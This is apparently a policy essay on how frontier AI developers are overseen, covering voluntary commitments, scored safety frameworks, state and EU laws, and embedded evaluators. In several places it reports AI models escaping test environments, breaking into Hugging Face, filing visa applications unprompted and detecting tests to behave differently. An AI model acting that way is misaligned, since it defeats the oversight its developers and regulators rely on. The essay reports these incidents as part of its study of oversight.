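Congress has not passed the law that Amodei proposed, so the leading AI developers still work mainly under their own promises. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) calls such commitments the mechanism that actually governs the most capable AI systems. Rost also borrows a test of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens, which requires that outsiders can see what a company did and that a competent body can demand an explanation and impose consequences.

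### The promises of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 President Joe Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight voluntary commitments. They promised to test models before release, with help from outsiders, and to tell governments and one another what they learned about risks. They would guard the weights of unreleased models, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy. They would also publish reports on what their models could and could not do, invite outsiders to report flaws, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Finally, they promised to study AI's risks to society and to apply AI to problems such as disease.

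Eight more companies, including Cohere and Nvidia, signed that September. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

The commitments gave nobody the job of checking whether companies kept them, and they let each company decide how much testing was enough. The companies did say they meant the commitments to last until laws covering much the same ground came into force.

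The British and South Korean governments obtained a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed at first, and others joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The framework had to explain at what point a severe risk would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that point.

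This promise went further than anything on the 2023 list because it committed companies to stop. But each company set its own threshold and judged whether a model had reached it, so a company could keep the promise by setting the threshold high. The main safeguard was that anyone could read the framework and object.

### How the companies scored

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve developers that had published a framework and six that had promised one but not published it: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

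*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to score all 16 signatories on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A company that scored zero on security may have had no defences worth mentioning, or it may have kept quiet because describing its defences publicly would help a thief. Readers cannot tell which from public documents, but an inspector who was bound to secrecy and could visit the company would be able to find out, much as NRC staff read the nuclear industry's confidential evaluations.

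Stelling and her co-authors work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each criterion, giving more credit for a firm promise than for a phrase such as "may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two more checked it for consistency.

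Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard and acknowledged that a young industry would naturally fall short of practices that other industries developed over decades.

Their second comparison partly answers that objection. They gave an imaginary company the best score that any of the twelve had achieved on each criterion, as if it had copied all its competitors' best provisions. It scored 54%, three times the median. Developers near the median can therefore hardly argue that nobody in the industry could promise more.

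All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining the greatest risk they would accept. They tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, so a company could accept more risk every year without changing its text. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which Stelling and colleagues thought could let standards slip across the industry.

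### What the scores leave out

These scores measure what companies wrote, and companies may do more or less than that. xAI committed in its framework to sharing its test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limitations and safety testing. An early draft of the framework also set specific limits on dangerous abilities. The final version, published a month after Grok 4's release, omitted them, and the model's hacking skills exceeded the limits in the draft.

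A developer that writes down a third of all good practices and follows half of what it wrote would score twice as high as one that writes down a sixth and follows all of it, even though both follow a sixth of good practices. The scorers also gave credit for a process without being able to judge its quality, so a company could earn marks for promising an outside audit and then hire an auditor who knew little about AI.

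The choice of evidence changes the ranking too. Stelling and colleagues put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21% to 20%, because Meta's framework was more explicit. AI Lab Watch, a site that also considers what companies do, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI ranked G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, third, and had helped to write G42's framework. The researchers disclosed this. A framework written with their advice would probably do well on their criteria even if they scored it fairly.

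The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader, covering companies' safety research as well, and a panel of experts assigns its grades. In the December 2025 edition, no company scored above a C+ overall, and none scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people. The scorers disagree about which company is ahead, but none of them found a developer whose public record would meet the standards of an older dangerous industry. Anthropic and others have since rewritten their frameworks, so some of the documents scored are out of date.

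### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

It can be hard to hold a company to even a simple promise. In 2023 Google promised to publish reports on significant new models. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card. It called the release experimental and said it would publish a card when the model became generally available. About three weeks later it published a short one, which critics said gave too little detail on safety testing, and a fuller report came later. In August 2025, 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google maintained that it had kept them.

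The two sides largely agreed on the facts but disagreed about whether a model that anyone can try counts as released if the company calls it an experiment. The critics have the better argument, because the label doesn't make a dangerous model any safer. But nobody had the authority to settle the question, so Google followed its own interpretation. The delay itself probably did no harm, but a company whose tests had gone badly could use the same label, and the public would learn the results only after the model was in use.

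### The White House accord

The 2026 accord addresses some of the complaints about the earlier promises. Six executives signed it with Donald Trump on 29 September: Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for SpaceX, which now owns xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed in both 2023 and 2024, did not sign it. Zuckerberg said the executives had drafted the principles themselves, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

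Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the one-page text. Each company undertakes to have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. These controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
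3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and sees that problems are put right.

Infosecurity Magazine notes that the wording about hacking follows the testing incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The Associated Press reported that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. The main advance since 2023 is that auditors will examine a company's controls as well as its models, and particular directors will be responsible for acting on what the auditors find.

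The accord has no penalties or means of enforcement (NDTV Profit, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and likened it to a constitution, which courts can enforce, unlike the accord. House Speaker Mike Johnson described it more accurately as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments.

The accord does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will follow. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, adds that it provides for no common auditor or testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was auditing, or agree to a scope so narrow that it excluded the worst risks. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may perform them, but anyone can confirm by reading the accord that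 these details are missing.

An AI developer that picks and pays its auditor can take its business elsewhere, as bond issuers could with the rating agencies.

The auditor's task is also limited to assessing whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. An auditor could so truthfully report that a weak control was working as designed. Outside certification of chemical companies' management systems had a similar limit.

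By Bovens's test, the accord does best at making a company explain itself, because its directors will hear from auditors whom managers cannot simply ignore. But those directors are part of the company. None of the four layers requires anyone to publish an audit, and no outside body can punish a company for bad results.

### What has happened since September

On 4 October Trump announced a task force of senior officials, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day work period that ends in mid-February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force asked the president's science advisers to assess three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of AI models.

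A model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The incident had already prompted the task force to act.

The accord itself contained no dates. Officials met the six companies on 3 December, nine weeks after the signing, and agreed the first ones:

| What each company is to do | Deadline |
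|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over model safety | End of December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt its own minimum standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord | End of January 2027 |

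Companies must monitor alignment and "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" under the plans due in December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord's dates make it easier to check than the 2023 commitments were, since by New Year's Day anyone will be able to ask each company to name its auditor.

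They are weaker on more important points. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company also writes its own minimum standards, which are due a month after the auditor arrives. The auditor could usefully criticise the drafts during that month, but if it helps to write the standards, it will later be assessing its own work, which is one of the conflicts Desai described.

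Companies are still making new promises. The day after the Washington meeting, executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies attended a reception at Buckingham Palace, where King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles. One principle is that AI developers and deployers should share responsibility for foreseeable harm. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the principles are not meant to shape future regulation.

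### A standards body for AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, co-founder and then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a more demanding arrangement, a global AI watchdog led by the U.S. He told Axios that it was time for a more "systematic" approach to regulation (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). He stepped down as chief executive in August but remains chair, and has said he will spend more time on policy.

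In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis suggests that the United States set up a body to test the most advanced models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological threats and deception. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The industry would provide most of the money, because good staff and large-scale tests are expensive. Any model, from any country, that did well enough on a set of benchmarks would count as "frontier" and need testing, while less capable models would be exempt.

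At first, developers would share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. The body would update its tests about every three months and eventually write secret ones, so that developers could not train their models to pass. If the dangers grew, the body could coordinate a slowdown.

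Hassabis's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Its members fund it, much as utilities fund INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body. But FINRA has formal powers that INPO lacks. Almost every firm that deals in securities with the public must belong, and FINRA can fine brokers or ban them from the business.

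The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. FINRA generally cannot adopt a rule until the SEC has published it for comment and approved it. The SEC can also inspect FINRA, hear appeals from firms that FINRA punishes, and overturn FINRA's decisions. FINRA is therefore only partly self-regulation, because the industry pays for the work and does much of it, but a public body with legal powers can correct it.

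Even two layers of oversight can fail. FINRA and the SEC both examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage, a FINRA member, without discovering his fraud, which collapsed in 2008. Their powers were of little use because the examiners did not follow up on warning signs. An AI standards body would need staff who could recognise a misleading test result, and Rost warns that recent models can detect testing and change their behaviour.

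In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says the companies had first wanted federal oversight but were now reportedly planning an authority of their own. If they leave out the federal supervisor, the authority will be like FINRA without the SEC, and it would not count as external oversight in the sense used here because the companies it tested would control it. Hassabis's version could count once testing became compulsory, provided that the industry did not control the board.

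### Reasons to start with promises

Voluntary schemes are quick. The Biden administration got its first commitments less than eight months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, while the American government took about thirteen years to write its policy on experiments like those with H5N1. AI models change much faster than viruses, so a law that named particular tests could be out of date within months. Hassabis's plan to revise the tests every quarter would suit a specialist body better than a legislature.

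Companies also have the expertise to assess their models. Ramos, a former UNESCO official who opposes leaving oversight to the industry, accepts that a government would need much new expertise to assess a frontier model in 30 days. Until governments have it, the companies' own specialists may find more problems than an official inspector would.

Promises can also become law. Rules in California and the European Union now refer to the kind of framework that companies promised at Seoul. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that a bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, includes many of the accord's principles, such as independent evaluation. The paper also says that the accord does not call for legislation now. The signatories wrote only that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

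These arguments support using voluntary commitments as a first step but not relying on them alone, because after three years of promises the scorers still could not verify much of what the companies had done. A government can let specialists design the tests and still require companies to take them.

### Objections from regulators and smaller rivals

Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, thinks self-regulation may be worse than useless because it can hold off real rules. She cites Meta, which began a series of self-governance initiatives around 2018. Khan argues that these seemed designed to forestall government scrutiny, and that jury trials have since revealed that the company was concealing evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. Meta is one of the six signatories, though its conduct cannot show what all six will do.

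Khan would start with existing laws on negligence, defective products and deception, and would hold executives personally liable for unlawful acts. These laws mostly work after somebody has been hurt, which is inadequate if the harm could be catastrophic, so she also wants Congress to consider mandatory testing and independent supervision. Her claim that Amodei has proposed letting AI companies police themselves is not entirely fair. His plan to let competitors coordinate a slowdown does rely on the companies, but he had also asked for a law that would let the government block a dangerous model.

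Ramos argues that Hassabis's plan would give AI companies too much influence over how the body is run, funded and organised, and that companies which profit from a product should not be the only ones to decide how much risk society accepts. She would rather have governments call for any slowdown themselves and build an independent institution with its own experts.

Her objection to industry funding matters less if every developer has to pay a fee to the same body, because none of them can then threaten to switch to a more lenient one. In that respect, Hassabis's body would be more independent than an auditor hired under the accord. Who controls the board and the pass mark matters more, and his essay covers both only briefly. He would have the body consult the developers when it develops its first tests, which is sensible given what they know but lets them influence how hard the tests are.

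Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accuses the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but asks who will write them, who will have a say and "whose interests the rules are protecting" (quoted by Taha in *AI Safety Fears Rise As OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Work On Self-Regulatory Body*). Cohere has its own interests, and its framework scored lowest of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues examined. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, so a smaller company might face no tests unless its models reached the frontier. It would then be tested under rules that its largest competitors had helped to write.

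Crowell & Moring think the accord may also raise antitrust concerns, because its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. Federal supervision on FINRA's model would help with both the worry about a cartel and the legal risk. A company like Cohere could object to a proposed rule before it took effect, and officials who did not work for its competitors would decide whether to approve the rule.

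## Laws and outside evaluators that check AI developers

Some of what AI developers promised in 2023 and 2024 has become law. California and the European Union already require companies with the most powerful models to address severe risks and report serious incidents, and New York will do the same from January 2027. In all three places, the developer still writes its own safety framework. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) set out the main terms:

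| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Enforceable against model developers since 2 August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours in urgent cases | Developers must report to the EU's AI Office |
| Who can check | The attorney general can sue, but no audit is compulsory | A new state office and a university centre will review frameworks | The AI Office can demand documents and test models |
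| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### California and New York

SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it requires the most from those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Before deploying a new model, they must also publish a report on its abilities, limitations and safety tests. A company that released a model weeks before its safety report, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, would now risk a penalty.

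SB 53 doesn't require anyone outside the company to check its framework. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, provided for outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after technology companies objected. Its sponsor left the audits out of SB 53, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The state can punish a developer for lying about whether it follows its framework, but a developer that writes an undemanding framework and follows it faces little risk under that rule.

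The definition of a reportable incident also leaves gaps. According to the National Law Review, a loss of control is reportable if it causes death or injury, and OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody. The break-in may still have been reportable, because the definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls. The two claims in California's lawsuit over the break-in, as IBTimes UK describes them, rest on much older areas of law.

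New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), it defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The main difference from California is that New York has set up an office to supervise developers within the department that regulates its banks and insurers. A new centre at Binghamton University will evaluate AI systems and help the office review the frameworks that companies submit. The state has opened its registration website, and its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

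Other states are moving towards audits. From the start of 2027, Illinois will require independent audits of whether developers comply with its safety law. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that will require AI auditors in California to register with the state. Auditors may not assess their own earlier work or have a financial interest that could bias them. These rules would prevent some of the conflicts of interest that the White House accord does not. But they do not require developers to hire an auditor, and registration was not due to become compulsory until 2029, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Newsom has since ordered officials to speed up the work and to consider placing state-approved verifiers inside AI companies. On 18 November California published recommendations for further laws, including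 safety standards and continuing oversight, according to Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026).

### The European Union

The EU's rules go further because they require outside testing. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible, told reporters in November that developers of very capable models must have external experts test them and must monitor them once they are on the market, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Developers that follow the code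 still write their own safety frameworks, as OpenAI did with its Frontier Governance Framework.

But the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can check more than the framework. It can require a developer to produce documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model itself, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, less than a month after gaining the power to do so. That autumn, it asked Anthropic and OpenAI further questions about models that had escaped their test environments.

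By early December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps before the end of the month, but had not opened them. Its spokesperson said it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

The size of the penalty affects whether a developer will report an incident that nobody else has noticed. California can charge at most $1 million for one violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a fine of 3% of annual turnover would be about $2 billion. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a company of this size $50 million in lost business, and that if it kept quiet there would be a 10% chance of discovery, after which it would lose the $50 million and also pay the fine. With a $1 million fine, keeping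 quiet would cost $5.1 million on average, far less than reporting. With a $2 billion fine, it would cost $205 million on average, so reporting would be cheaper.

Even large fines cannot make companies report incidents they have not noticed. Virkkunen said the Commission had received incident reports but still lacked an overall picture, partly because companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Her officials had learned of some cases from the press.

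### Testing by consent and demands for documents in Washington

The US government tests frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which focuses on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. By May 2026, CAISI had agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) notes that these agreements are voluntary and that CAISI describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. CAISI may well find serious problems, but a developer that disliked its findings could stop cooperating, so the testing counts as expert advice rather than external oversight under the definition used here.

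The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can compel companies to provide information. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Two weeks later a spokesperson confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to Axios, as cited in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

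The FTC has authority over unfair or deceptive practices, so it is well placed to find out whether a company lied about its safeguards. But a company that accurately described a dangerous experiment might not have deceived anyone. When the investigation became public, the agency had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

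### Evaluators who work inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with continuing access to its models and staff. These evaluators can watch a model during training, follow decisions about it and ask employees what worries them, whereas an ordinary outside tester usually receives a model and a deadline.

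Anthropic went first, announcing on 15 October that it had given employee-like access to METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted content.

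The right to object means readers can be warned that a report may be incomplete. Days before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking considerable control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic had become more flexible by the time it reached an agreement with METR.

Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic plans an intermediate level that would let evaluators see more and publish without approval, subject to redactions they could challenge. Because "an embedded evaluator" can mean anything from a reviewer of one chapter to a small team with its own desks, outsiders need to know which kind a company is offering.

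Anthropic chose all of these evaluators. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a standard for independence that rules out evaluators that own shares in the company. But evaluators can depend on AI developers financially in other ways. Hatheway reports that METR receives computing credits from the laboratories it works with. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture, and each expects to spend at least $1 billion over five years building capacity for evaluations. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it has some reason to avoid a finding that would frighten its clients. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund such work and no standard for what evaluators should see.

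Hassabis proposed that the industry fund evaluators through a single body. Evaluators would depend less on the companies they assess if that body also assigned them to those companies.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October, after Altman made his promise but before it was fulfilled, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, wrote that the company told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

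Balesni said he was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that OpenAI suspected him of leaking its intellectual property, which he denied doing. All three fired employees signed a letter urging the company to keep working with outside researchers, and warned that their dismissal was frightening former colleagues into silence, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

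OpenAI replied that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that its investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what their letter described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns and that it agreed with the letter's recommendations. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reprints the statement. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes an earlier *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

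Both sides therefore connect the dismissals with outside evaluators, but they disagree about whether the researchers told the evaluators anything they should not have. OpenAI published no evidence. It may have had good reasons, since employers seldom discuss such cases in public, but outsiders cannot tell who is right. Whoever is right, a researcher who doesn't know which conversation got a colleague dismissed will probably say less to the next evaluator.

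The researchers Balesni and Korbak had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to break with METR, but on 16 November OpenAI named METR one of its first four embedded assessors.

### OpenAI's narrower version

The other three are Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will test whether models, including some unreleased ones, could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

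These are useful questions, and the assessors can see source code and training data that outsiders rarely get. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the employee-like access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation.

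An approved list has one advantage after the October dismissals, which is that employees know which conversations are allowed. But it also lets managers see who is talking. An employee with bad news about a manager would need to speak privately, and in October METR had asked developers to permit private interviews.

OpenAI answered that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily, but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's commitment. That conclusion seems right because, although a modest start is reasonable for a new practice, the public had been told to expect something else.

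Even METR's access at Anthropic does not include the power to stop anything. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues observe in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot halt the work. The nuclear industry's inspectors could not close a reactor either, but they could go to a regulator that could, whereas an embedded evaluator in the United States has no such regulator.

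### Models that nobody outside can see

Customers, journalists and rival companies test released models every day, but they cannot test models that a company keeps for itself. Those models may be more capable and have fewer safeguards. The models behind the Hugging Face break-in were still in internal testing.

Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (24 November 2026) reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that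 it might slow down or hold back.

Anthropic's answer shows the weakness in rules that apply only at release. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Under such rules, a company that did so could use a dangerous model to write code and build its successor without ever having to publish a report on that model.

The laws only partly cover unreleased models. Under SB 53, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, and New York will require similar summaries. These are valuable because they are required even when a model hasn't been released, but developers assess the risks and write the summaries themselves. In Europe, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, an official said the Commission would not apply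 the AI Act during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened in the Hugging Face case. On that reading, European regulators can act only after containment has failed. Companies may dispute even that, since some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on sale.

To find incidents in a company's test records, inspectors would also need access to its search tools and to staff who can explain the results. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Anthropic found its four incidents of unauthorised access after scanning about 141,000 records of its own tests. If each incident appeared in one record, an inspector who read 1,000 records at random would have had about a 3% chance of seeing any of them. Embedded evaluators can have the tools and staff they need, but a distant regulator usually doesn't.

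Rosenbacke and colleagues want each company to name the person who can stop a model's training or use, and to say whether anyone has tested that power in front of independent observers. Publishing this would reveal no technical secrets. It would also have been useful to ask OpenAI for this information before June 2026, when its on-call staff saw the alarm and let the test continue.

### Objections to outside oversight

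Regulators may not understand what they are inspecting. The European unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026), and Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. This is a serious concern, because the FAA was badly outnumbered at Boeing. But a regulator needs only enough specialists to choose which claims to check and to recognise an evasive answer, not enough to repeat all of a developer's tests. The Commission can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts (The Brussels Times, *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, 2026). Governments can build this expertise if they fund it. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 while EU officials were still negotiating for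 access (The Decoder, *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*).

Fixed costs favour large companies, as Le Pogam argued in criticising Amodei's proposals. The state laws reduce this advantage by exempting smaller companies from the most demanding duties, though a company that grows past $500 million takes them on the following year. Differences between states add to the cost, since a developer may have to report the same incident within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. A single federal law would be simpler, and the Trump administration has given this as one reason for discouraging state regulation. This is a good argument for replacing the state laws with an equally strong federal law, but Congress has not passed one.

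Secrets could leak through inspectors. A copy of a powerful model would be worth stealing, and the Commission has not given specific answers when reporters have asked how it would protect any model it received. Evaluators can avoid most of this risk by working on the developer's premises and not taking a copy of the model. METR's six staff at Anthropic add about 0.1% to the number of people working there. Trade secrets are harder to protect, because an evaluator may need to know how a company trained a model in order to judge it. A regulator bound to secrecy could read those details and publish only its conclusions, as long as it also said what it had left out.

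A government with power over AI could abuse it. Officials might approve a friendly company's model and delay a critic's, or demand a dangerous capability for themselves. The FTC was also expected to examine METR, according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*. The agency may have had legitimate questions about what METR knew, but an evaluator investigated for its work may become more cautious, whatever the agency's motive. This objection is strongest against secret decisions by officials who answer to one politician, and weaker against New York's arrangement, in which the attorney general must bring a civil action to obtain a penalty. If the power is left with a few executives, they could abuse it too, and the public cannot vote them out.

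The last common objection is that foreign rivals will not wait. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Amodei himself thinks the need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down. Compulsory delays do carry this risk, but most of the duties described here delay nothing. A company can report an incident within three days, or let an evaluator read its test records, without losing its lead. New York's law also covers any frontier model operating in the state, wherever its developer is based, so foreign developers must comply if they want customers there. New York cannot regulate a model that a foreign government keeps for its own use. To check such models, countries would have to inspect one another, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do at their missile sites in 1987, although a training run is probably easier to hide than a missile.

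## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Hardly any of these institutions governed themselves completely. Most had a funder, a regulator or an attorney general in the background, and the cases differ mainly in what that outside body could see and what it was willing to do.

| Case | What the trust rested on | Could outsiders see failures? | Could anyone outside stop the work? | Worst harm | Competition | What happened |
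|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
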